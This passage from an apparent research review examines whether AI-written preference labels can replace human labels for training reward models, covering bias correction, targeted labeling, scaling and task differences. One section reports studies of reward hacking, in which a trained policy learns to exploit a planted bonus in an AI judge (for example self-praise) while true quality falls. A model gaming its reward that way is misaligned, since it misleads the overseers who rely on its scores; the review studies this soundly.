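2. They looked for its mistakes on the gold pairs and retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool. A gold pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight similar ones. If it gave the human's choice a probability *p* above 0.5, the number was 8(1 − *p*), rounded up, so four pairs at 0.6 and one at 0.95.
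3. Several language models labeled the retrieved pairs and combined their votes. Their prompt included up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels, to show how people had judged such cases.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and needed no new human labels. The researchers trained a separate reward model on the gold set alone. They kept a pair if this model and either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models agreed with its existing label. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of the labels it would have reversed. Filtering with two older reward models gave only 71% and 60%.

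People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final 26 million. The number may be much lower, because fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the researchers' estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, that many labels would cost $8,000 to $84,000.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, which test how often a reward model picks the better response. The previous best open model, with almost nine times as many parameters, averaged 73.8%. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the new reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, while one trained with the same company's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model averaged 34.4.

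To find out how much the human labels mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds without them. Language models and the current reward model did all the filtering. Some versions also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and put those pairs back into the training set.

| Training data after eight rounds | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs | 79.0 | 74.2 |
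| Filtered pairs plus reversed ones | 83.0 | 74.5 |

The original, unfiltered labels scored 72.2, so filtering without people gained about 2 points, while the full procedure gained almost 11. The researchers lacked the time or budget to run the second stage without human guidance, and they did not train policies on these versions.

A smaller experiment raises doubts about how much the annotators themselves contributed. When they saw just the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference between the sets of pairs used in the test. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written descriptions, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. Ordinary crowd workers usually label without such help, so their labels might be a much weaker guide.

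Stronger AI labelers may also need less guidance. When all the language models in the project voted on the benchmarks, they averaged 86.0% with no further training, about the same as the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. They did better on questions with correct answers and worse on most of the others. The vote included newer models than those used early in the project, so the comparison without people might turn out differently today.

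### Choosing which pairs people should judge

If people label randomly chosen pairs, they spend much of their time on ones the AI labeler already gets right. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) try to send people the likely mistakes instead. GPT-4o labels the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. Strong support suggests that the label fits the general pattern. If the reward model strongly favors the other response, the researchers reverse the label without human review. People judge the pairs ranked just above the reversed ones, where the label looks doubtful but the reward model is less certain.

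For the next round, the researchers count each human label four times and leave out many of the doubtful AI labels. They run this process on a quarter of the dataset, then have the final reward model label all of it. People ended up labeling 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained policies with the SFT model:

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
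|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Another test, which used the weaker GPT-4o mini, supports the argument against pooling. After five rounds on dialogue, the reward model's accuracy was 75.7% with no human labels. Adding targeted human labels to the larger set of AI labels raised it only to 75.8%. When the human labels were also repeated and doubtful AI labels dropped, accuracy reached 87.7%.

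The figure of 6% to 7% is probably too optimistic, though. Before the experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, 25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries. They used these edited labels as the human labels in all the experiments. Labels that already fit one reward model's pattern are easier for another to recover, and making the edits required every human label in the dataset. Xu and colleagues report that the edits improved the policy trained on all human labels, from 51.0% to 55.7% on dialogue and from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries. This suggests that many of the reversals were right, but it doesn't show that 6% would be enough with unedited labels.

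Developers can also use past data to learn which pairs benefit from human judgment. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and AI labels, then chose the mix with the best predicted performance. They used about 10,000 pairs that had both kinds of label. The chosen mix produced better reward models than either kind alone, and the method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. They found that human labels helped most on prompts with, for example, moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests, so the prompts that look hardest are not always the best ones to send to people.

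*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes sending difficult pairs to a stronger, more expensive AI judge rather than to people. That could save money when the reward model is merely weak. But if the judge shares the AI labeler's bias, it will confirm the mistakes that human labels are supposed to catch.

### When selected pairs distort the correction

Sending people mostly difficult pairs conflicts with subtracting the bias, because those pairs aren't representative. In the made-up dataset of 10,000 pairs, the labeler runs 5 points high overall. Suppose it runs 17 points high on 2,000 hard pairs and 2 points high on 8,000 easy ones. If the developer sends people a random 10% of the hard pairs and 1% of the easy ones, they judge 200 hard pairs and 80 easy ones. The average bias in that sample is 12.7 points. Subtracting it from the labeler's 60% gives 47.3%, which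 is further from the true 55% than the uncorrected 60%.

The developer can fix this by counting each hard pair 10 times and each easy pair 100 times, in line with their chances of selection:

$$\frac{200 \times 10 \times 17 + 80 \times 100 \times 2}{2{,}000 + 8{,}000} = 5$$

This works only if every pair has some chance of being sent to a person and the developer knows that chance. A rule that sends only the most doubtful pairs would not qualify. Pairs with a low chance of selection also get large weights, which makes the estimate less stable. Xia and colleagues leave actively chosen human labels to future work.

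Skywork's human labels were also unrepresentative because the annotators prioritized objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. About three quarters of the labeled pairs were objective anyway, so this was a sensible way to get many clear labels quickly. But AI labelers often pick a clear winner where people are split, and a gold set with few such pairs gives little information about how to correct that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

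### When the human labels are biased

A correction can only move the AI labels toward the judgments of the people who supplied the human ones. If hurried annotators pick the long response 55% of the time and careful readers would pick it 50% of the time, the debiased figure is still 55%, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the problem. The choice of annotators matters here for the same reason it does in ordinary RLHF. Jha found that crowd workers and experts sometimes favor opposite responses.

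Using fewer human labels makes each one more influential. In the example with 400 human labels and 10,000 AI ones, each human label counts 25 times as much in the loss as an AI label. One careless annotator who judged a quarter of the 400 pairs could noticeably shift the correction for the whole dataset. Targeted labeling adds to the risk, because a pair with a wrong human label can look like a difficult pair. Xu and colleagues say they edited the human labels first because errors would otherwise spread from one round to the next.

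Developers can look for such errors with influence functions, which estimate how much a single training label changes a model's performance. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions (2025)* reports that these functions can detect labeler bias in preference data and help non-experts label more like experts. But measuring performance requires labels that the developer already trusts, so someone still has to decide whose judgment to rely on.

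A small human set at least makes careful labeling affordable. At $10 per judgment, five experts could each label the 400 pairs for $20,000, while one expert label for each of the 10,000 pairs would cost $100,000. With five labels per pair, the developer could also see where the experts disagree.

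## Whether parity would survive more data

The Google study compared AI and human labels at one dataset size per task, with at most about 92,000 pairs. A developer who replaced human labels would probably use far more, since low cost is the main reason to switch. A tie at 92,000 pairs doesn't guarantee a tie at 10 million, because extra labels average out random errors but don't reduce systematic bias. As the dataset grows, a labeler that makes many random errors can overtake one with a small bias.

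### Random errors make each label worth less

Suppose a share *p* of people prefer response A to response B. A labeler reports the preference of a randomly chosen person but flips it with probability ε. The share of its labels that favor A is then

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = 0.5 + (1-2\varepsilon)(p - 0.5)$$

If 60% of people prefer A and the labeler flips a quarter of its labels, 55% of the labels favor A. The flips cut A's lead over an even split from 10 points to 5. Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes four times as many labels, or 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many for a flip rate of ε. The argument that cheap, noisy labels can be good value is based on this multiplier.

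| Share of labels flipped | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30% of the labels flipped, accuracy was between 79% and 95% of its best level, and above 90% in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. If a reward model's best accuracy was 70%, then 79% of that is about 55%, only five points better than guessing.

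The reward models' predictions also moved toward 50% as the researchers flipped more labels. This matches the formula, in which random flips shrink every lead but don't reverse any as long as ε is below one half.

### Systematic bias leaves a floor

Now suppose the labeler leans toward one kind of response. Take a developer who wants to estimate a single number, such as the share of people who prefer the longer of two answers to a certain kind of question. The expected squared error of the estimate is

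$$\text{error}^2 = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}$$

where *b* is the labeler's bias, *s*² is the variance of a single label and *N* is the number of labels. For a share near 50%, *s*² is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the AI labeler's rate is 3 points too high, *b*² is 0.0009 however many labels the developer buys. Taking the square root gives a typical error in percentage points:

| Number of labels | Unbiased human labels | AI labels with a 3-point bias |
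|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 278 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 |

So about 278 human labels (0.25 divided by 0.0009) do as well as unlimited AI labels. A lower price for AI labels hardly changes this. If ten AI labels cost as much as one human label, AI labels are the better buy for any budget below the price of 250 human labels. At a hundred to one, the limit is 275, and it never exceeds 278 at any price. The size of the bias matters far more. Matching unlimited AI labels takes 2,500 human labels if the bias is 1 point and 25 if it is 10 points.

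A reward model estimates many such quantities at once, because it has to learn how people weigh length, accuracy, tone and much else across many kinds of prompt. These figures therefore don't apply directly to the Google study. If they did, a 3-point bias should have shown up long before 92,000 pairs. Suppose instead that the 92,000 pairs divide evenly among 1,000 separate questions like the one above, giving each 92 labels. The typical error is then 5.2 points with human labels and 6.0 with AI labels, a difference that an experiment could easily miss. With 10 million pairs, each question gets 10,000 labels, and the typical error is 0.5 points with human labels and 3.0 with AI labels.

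This calculation can't locate the real crossover, because the figure of 1,000 is invented and a reward model applies what it learns from one kind of prompt to similar ones. It only shows that a large gap could appear with more data even after a real tie at 92,000 pairs.

Two of its assumptions favor human labels. The first is that human labels are unbiased. If the annotators' tastes differ from those of the people who will use the model, human labels also have some error that more data won't remove, and the AI labeler's could be lower. The second is that a 3-point error matters. An error of that size changes which response wins only when people are almost evenly split, and then the wrong response displeases only slightly more people than the right one would.

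### How quickly extra labels stop helping

Even perfect labels bring diminishing returns. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the Reddit comparisons Google later used, OpenAI trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons and found that each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1%. At that rate, increasing from 64,000 to 10 million comparisons would add about 8%, though disagreement among annotators would probably end the gains sooner.

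Gains from more data vary a lot between datasets. Shen and colleagues found average gains of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling on the dataset that improved fastest, with smaller gains for larger reward models. On a general benchmark, more data often made no difference or made results worse, and 10,000 pairs from one dataset beat 140,000 from another. Labeling millions of poorly chosen pairs may therefore bring no improvement, whether humans or AI do the labeling.

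Accuracy is only a step toward better responses, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the reward itself grows. They found that the gain over the starting policy is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

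The square root of a logarithm comes from treating training as a search for the best response. If the rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve, the best of 100 random draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each hundredfold increase in draws adds less than the one before. *M* comparisons can cover at most 2*M* different responses, so labels can't help the developer do better than the best of 2*M* draws. The KL budget sets a separate limit, because a policy that must stay close to its starting point can't concentrate on the few best responses even if the labels identify them.

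To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot site. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. Finally, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used each small reward model to choose the best of *N* responses, and recorded the gold reward at whichever *N* worked best.

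For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for the square root of *M*, and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The advantage of the square root of log *M* over log *M* was statistically significant only for the two larger reward models.

With this formula, we can estimate what a much larger dataset would have been worth to Google:

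$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 10{,}000{,}000}{\log 92{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{16.1}{11.4}} \approx 1.19$$

About 109 times as many labels would add roughly 19% to the gain in reward. The fitted curves also include a constant that changes this percentage, and growth in proportion to log *M* would give 41%. The estimate also assumes that the developer can let the policy move further from its starting point, which is necessary to benefit from the extra labels. If the KL budget was already the tighter limit, the extra labels add nothing.

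The researchers also tested noisy labels, drawing each one at random with the odds set by the gap in gold reward, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's choice. The same curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation. If a third of labels flip at random, the multiplier is 9, so 300,000 noisy labels are equivalent to about 33,000 clean ones. By the formula, that lowers the gain in reward by only about 9%.

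This supports the case for replacement, because it means random errors do little harm once the dataset is large. But it also makes a low price less of an advantage, since buying ten times as many labels as Google had would add only about 10%.

The noisy labels had random errors and no systematic bias, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI feedback can replace human labels. With a biased labeler, the policy might follow the same curve when scored by the labeler's preferences but stop improving when scored by people's preferences. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work tests with human preferences and with actual policy training.

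### Fifteen million human votes

Human preference data exists on a much larger scale than the Google study used. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using users' votes as the preference labels. As the data grew, the models got steadily better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the point. The largest model also kept improving at recognizing correct answers in coding, mathematics and other subjects.

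On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't help at any model size. Chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4 labeled these tests. The researchers suspect that the Stack Exchange voters' tastes conflict with those of the test labelers, for example over how long an answer should be. If so, human labels alone can produce a bias floor, because extra votes only give a more exact picture of Stack Exchange users' preferences, which differ somewhat from those of chatbot users.

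The same experiment shows that some bias does disappear with more data. Early in training, the reward models relied on length more than the voters did. They were right on 82% of pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where voters had preferred the shorter one. With more data, the second figure rose while the first stayed about the same. Length is an easy pattern to learn, but the models needed many more examples to learn when it misleads.

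Part of a reward model's length bias can therefore come from having too little data, and more human or AI labels should reduce that part. The rest comes from the labelers' own preferences.

### Why harder optimization can expose a bias

A larger dataset also gives developers a reason to optimize harder, because the useful KL budget in the formula above grows with log *M*. A developer with 10 million labels might therefore let the policy move further than Google did, which could turn a harmless bias into a serious one.

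Overoptimization happens when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They also used a gold reward model in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward. When the method was to pick the best of several responses, the gold reward followed

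$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5. By the time *d* reaches 5, the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. More labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, while with fewer than about 2,000 labels the reward models barely beat guessing.

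Human labels don't prevent overoptimization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where people supplied the labels and judged the results, light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until people tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

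Random error alone shouldn't cause the decline, as long as extreme errors are rare. Gao and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, where the true reward and the noise each follow a bell curve. Choosing responses with higher scores always raises the true reward in this case, but by less than the scores suggest. If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, each extra point of score brings about 0.67 points of true reward. For quality to fall, extreme errors have to be more common than a bell curve allows, or the errors have to depend on something the policy can change, such as length.

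A labeler's bias is an error of that kind. Suppose people are evenly split between a long and a short response, while the AI labeler prefers the long one 53% of the time. The reward gap that corresponds to 53% is 0.12. If the starting policy writes each response half the time, the exact solution to the training objective depends on the KL penalty β as follows:

| KL penalty β | How often the best policy writes the long response |
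|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 92% |

A 3-point bias in the labels becomes a 42-point shift in the policy at a β of 0.05, the value Google used (its version of the objective would give 91%). This does no harm if people are indifferent, but it becomes harmful if the policy starts writing answers longer than any in the labeled pairs. People may find those answers tedious, but the reward model has only learned that longer is slightly better, so it may keep raising the score.

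In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a biased judge to observe this. An AI judge scored a 4-billion-parameter policy's responses against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The researchers trained the policy on the total and separately tracked the score without the bonus.

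In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The total score then kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good responses. The policy never exploited the bonus in the other two runs, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. But no run showed any exploitation in the first 60 steps, so a researcher who stopped there would probably have found the biased judge about as good as the unbiased one.

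The bonus was larger and simpler than most natural biases, and the policy learned directly from the judge's scores, as in direct RLAIF. A reward model between the judge and the policy might blur or exaggerate the bias. But *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that even without a planted bonus, policies can easily learn to exploit AI judges of mathematics with ordinary wrong solutions.

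The Google result therefore holds for a particular amount of optimization as well as a particular number of labels. The two policies trained for eight passes over the prompts with a fixed β, and more training on the same labels might have produced a difference between them.

### Two learning curves

Settling the matter would require plotting policy quality against the number of labels, with separate curves for human and AI labels. The first version of the Google paper, from 2023, has something close to this. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on different numbers of summary pairs and measured how often the models matched human choices. Accuracy leveled off after a few thousand pairs with AI labels but kept improving slightly with human labels.

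A bias floor would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of one because the less accurate reward model still trained an equally good policy.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train policies on human and AI labels for the same responses at several dataset sizes. The closest is Banerjee and colleagues' comparison at equal budgets, in which a large human-labeled dataset eventually beat the best AI-labeled result on helpfulness for two of three models. The curves seem to cross, as they would if the AI labels had a bias that more data would not remove. But the two datasets contained different responses, so the labels may not be the reason.

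The three positions predict different curves. If full replacement is right, the AI labeler's errors are mostly random, or its bias is too small for people to notice. Each AI label is then worth a fixed fraction of a human one, so the AI curve should be the human curve shifted to the right. With 25% random flips, 400,000 AI labels should train as good a policy as 100,000 clean human ones, and 4 million should match 1 million. If AI labels are less noisy than human ones, the curve shifts left instead. In both cases, a developer can make up any shortfall by buying more labels.

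Defenders of human labels should expect the AI curve to level off below the human one. The gap would be small at first and widen with more data and harder optimization, and the AI curve might even turn down under harder optimization. Diminishing returns flatten both curves, so the defenders would be proved right only if the human curve kept rising after the AI curve had stopped.

Supporters of mixing human and AI labels expect the same plateau for AI labels alone, but think a small human sample can raise it. In Xia and colleagues' error bound for debiased DPO, extra AI labels shrink only one term. If a developer has 5,000 human labels and keeps adding AI labels, the corrected curve should therefore rise above the uncorrected one, then also level off until the developer adds more human labels.

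## Whether parity depends on the task and on model size

A labeler that judges summaries well may judge videos poorly, so AI labels could match human ones on one task and fall short on another. The result could also change with the size of the labeler and the policy. Outside summarization and dialogue, few researchers have trained policies on both kinds of label. For most tasks, the only evidence is how often AI and human labels agree, which was a poor predictor of the finished policy's quality in the Google study.

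### Chat, creative writing and Chinese

The best-known figure for general chat in English comes from Zheng and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers in 2023. It agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agreed with one another (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, *Generative Reward Models*, 2024). The rate varied by topic, with GPT-4 matching human agreement on writing and roleplay but doing worse on mathematics and reasoning (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, 2026).

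There is little evidence on creative writing. If two readers often disagree about which story is better, an AI labeler can agree with them as often as they agree with each other, and its labels can still reflect quite different preferences. Nobody appears to have trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels for the same stories.

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI judgments of answers in Chinese. Three doctoral students and six AI models judged 300 pairs of answers to questions generated from China's catalog of undergraduate subjects. On average, two students agreed on 78% of pairs, a student and an AI model on 83%, and two AI models on 93%.

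The AI models may agree so often because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes. For a rough check, assume that every pair has one right answer and that all labelers make mistakes independently. Two labelers who are right with probabilities *a* and *b* then agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

By this formula, the students would each be right about 88% of the time and the AI models about 96%. A student and an AI model should then agree on 85% of pairs, close to the actual 83%. So there is little sign of mistakes that only the AI models share. The check can't detect mistakes that students and AI models have in common, such as favoring the longer answer.

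Jin and colleagues also report that models trained on their AI-labeled data outperformed models trained on existing open datasets. Those datasets had different prompts and responses, so the labels may not be the reason.

### Safety

In the Google study, AI labels did best on harmlessness, where they produced a safer policy than human labels did, even though the two agreed on only 72% of pairs. Later studies mostly test whether a single response breaks a rule. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, six people each checked 30 responses against a rule. An AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.

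Agreement falls when the question is less definite. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, reports high agreement on whether a response was a refusal but lower agreement on whether it had a sound psychological basis. On the second question, the AI judge's ratings averaged 0.56 points higher than one annotator's and 0.94 points higher than the other's. The researchers suspect that the annotators applied psychological theory in general, while the judge relied only on what could be inferred from a short message. If so, a clearer instruction might remove the difference.

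Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity, both from 1 to 7. They tested ten AI models with different prompts and rating scales. The models' average rating was off by only 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Errors on individual sentences were larger, averaging more than half a point in 83% of toxicity setups but only 3% of sentiment setups.

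Small design choices also caused bias. When the scale ran from −3 to 3, the AI models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic".

### Mathematics and code

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, developers can check the response against it and don't need a preference label. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten AI models 600 responses to very hard exam questions, along with the correct answers, and report that the models judged 96.5% of the responses correctly. The test almost guaranteed a high score, though, because the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the setups agreed on a response. That happened for 553 of the 600 responses, so the average accuracy on those 553 could not have fallen below 90%.

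The share of mistakes that were too lenient also differed between models, by as much as 56 percentage points, so even a very accurate labeler can have a systematic bias.

Tests can show whether code runs, but not whether people find it readable. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed human ratings of code summaries, commit messages (notes that describe a code change) and code readability. They evaluated the best AI judge from each original study and three newer models. For comparison, they held out one human rater at a time and measured how well that person's ratings matched the median of the others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

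| What the judges rated | Original AI judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of Java summaries | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Content of Python summaries | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
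| Readability | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The held-out person scored highest in every row, although the gap to the original judge on readability could be due to chance.

AI judges do better on narrower questions about code. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares three AI judges with people on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with people on specific checks, such as whether the agent had used up its resources. They struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

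*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of made-up code, reports 94% agreement between its judge and human labels on the outcome of a response, and 67% on the more detailed question of how the model had gone wrong. The 94% is probably too high, because the researchers re-examined every case where they disagreed with the judge before settling on the human label.

### Expert work

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority preference of three experts 75.3% of the time, on 100 samples. AI judges were stricter than the experts about whether a response satisfied a rubric.

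In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Two experts ranked six models' answers to each question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same answers. The researchers report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the agreement rate is (1 + τ)/2. That gives 67% agreement between two experts (τ = 0.34) and about 74% between the AI judge and an expert (τ = 0.47).

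Arnal and colleagues argue that the AI judge's higher figure is an artifact, because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. Its average scores ranged from 2.72 to 4.54, compared with 3.04 to 4.14 for the experts. But τ depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. The judge may instead have made fewer random errors than a single expert. It could also have recognized the general signs of a stronger model without following the details of each case.

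### Images and video

Preferences seem harder to label consistently when the response isn't text. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports 73% agreement for text answers, 63% for generated images and 61% for generated video. Agreement on video rose to 66% when the labels came with written critiques.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of AI feedback on video in *SAFESORA*. Crowd workers compared pairs of generated videos and marked each video for 12 kinds of harm. GPT-4o did the same from still frames. It agreed with people often on the harm labels but rarely on which video was better, and its agreement on preferences approached 50% as the researchers gave it more frames. They suggested that one frame is usually enough to reveal harm, while judging a video's quality requires seeing what happens over time. They concluded that AI could not yet replace human annotators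 for this task.

In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found a way to train video reward models without human labels. They make one aspect of a generated video worse, for example by shuffling its segments or rendering it again with a weaker generator, and label the original as the better video. As a check, people compared 360 of these pairs and agreed with the label on 347.

The researchers trained a reward model on 160,000 such pairs. They compared it with VideoReward, which has the same base model and design but learned from a larger set of human preferences. They also used each reward model to train a video generator, and people compared the results.

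| Test | Built-in labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model on VBench-2.0 | 60.1% | 56.3% |
| Reward model on VideoGen-RewardBench | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| Reward model on GenAI-Bench | 67.9% | 69.9% |
| Reward model on MJ-Bench-Video | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Trained generator's wins in human comparisons | 55.4% | 43.3% |

People preferred the generator trained without human labels, even though its reward model did worse on three of the four benchmarks. One possible reason is that labels in human preference benchmarks largely reflect which generator made each video. Li and colleagues could predict 74% to 78% of the labels from the pair of generators alone.

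This result supports replacing human labels, but not with AI feedback. GPT-4.1 preferred the original video to the shuffled one only 59% of the time, compared with 100% for people. An AI labeler like that would have mislabeled many of the reward model's training pairs.

### Why agreement varies between tasks

Across these tasks, AI labelers agree with people most on narrow factual questions, such as whether a model refused a request, and less when judging a whole response. This may be because whole responses are harder to judge, but some of the difference could come from how researchers measure agreement.

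When one answer is much more common, two labelers will often agree by chance. In Dai and colleagues' dataset, 76% of videos had no harm label of any kind. A labeler that always answered "no" would therefore be right at least 76% of the time in each of the 12 categories. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

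In the study of AI co-scientists, GPT-5-Thinking's 75.3% agreement gives a κ of 0.44, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73.9% gives 0.27. The implied chance agreement is 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But chance can't explain the whole pattern, because κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91 for the outcome labels in *Refusing the Impossible* and 0.71 for the rule violations in *EUDAIMONIA*.

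AI labelers seem to disagree with people even where people agree with each other. In data from He and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo's α was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python on code summaries where all three people gave the same score for content.

On the summaries where all three people gave different scores, GPT-4-turbo seemed to do better than a person. He and colleagues then replaced the AI judge with a held-out person, who appeared to have a similar advantage. Choosing items because certain raters disagreed makes those raters look unreliable, so anyone not involved in the selection looks better by comparison. Claims that AI judges beat people on contested items need the same check with a held-out person.

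A better explanation for the worst failures is that the AI labeler misses something people can see. This fits the shuffled videos, where people were unanimous, and perhaps the long agent logs. Such failures are more dangerous for training than disagreement over taste. When people are evenly split between two responses, either label will please about half of them. But a reward model trained by a labeler that can't tell when a video is out of order never learns to penalize that fault, and buying more labels doesn't help.

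### Labeler size, policy size and the gap between them

The effect of model size depends on how good the labeler is, how good the policy is, and how large the gap between them is. In the Google study, the policy was always the smallest PaLM 2 model, so a larger labeler also meant a larger gap, and we can't tell from the results whether the labeler's size or the gap mattered. Separating them would take several labelers, each used to train policies of several sizes.

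Within the PaLM 2 family, larger labelers agreed with people more often. Among the larger models that Jin and colleagues tested on Chinese, size made little difference. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 both agreed with the students on about 84% of pairs, while Qwen2-72B agreed on only 79%. In He and colleagues' work, each newer model beat the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. That test somewhat favored the original judges, because the original studies had picked the judge and prompt that best matched the same human ratings.

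How a developer uses an AI labeler can matter as much as the labeler's size. When Mahan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reason before giving a verdict and took a majority vote over 32 attempts, it matched 68% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, up from 52% without reasoning. Training on similar labels raised this to about 74%. An AI judge made those labels, so the gains show better agreement with another AI, but not necessarily with people.

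Agreement can also level off while labelers are still improving. In the calculation for Chinese, each student is right 88% of the time, so a perfect labeler would agree with a student on 88% of pairs. A labeler that is right 96% of the time would agree on 85%, and a researcher with 300 pairs could easily miss that difference.

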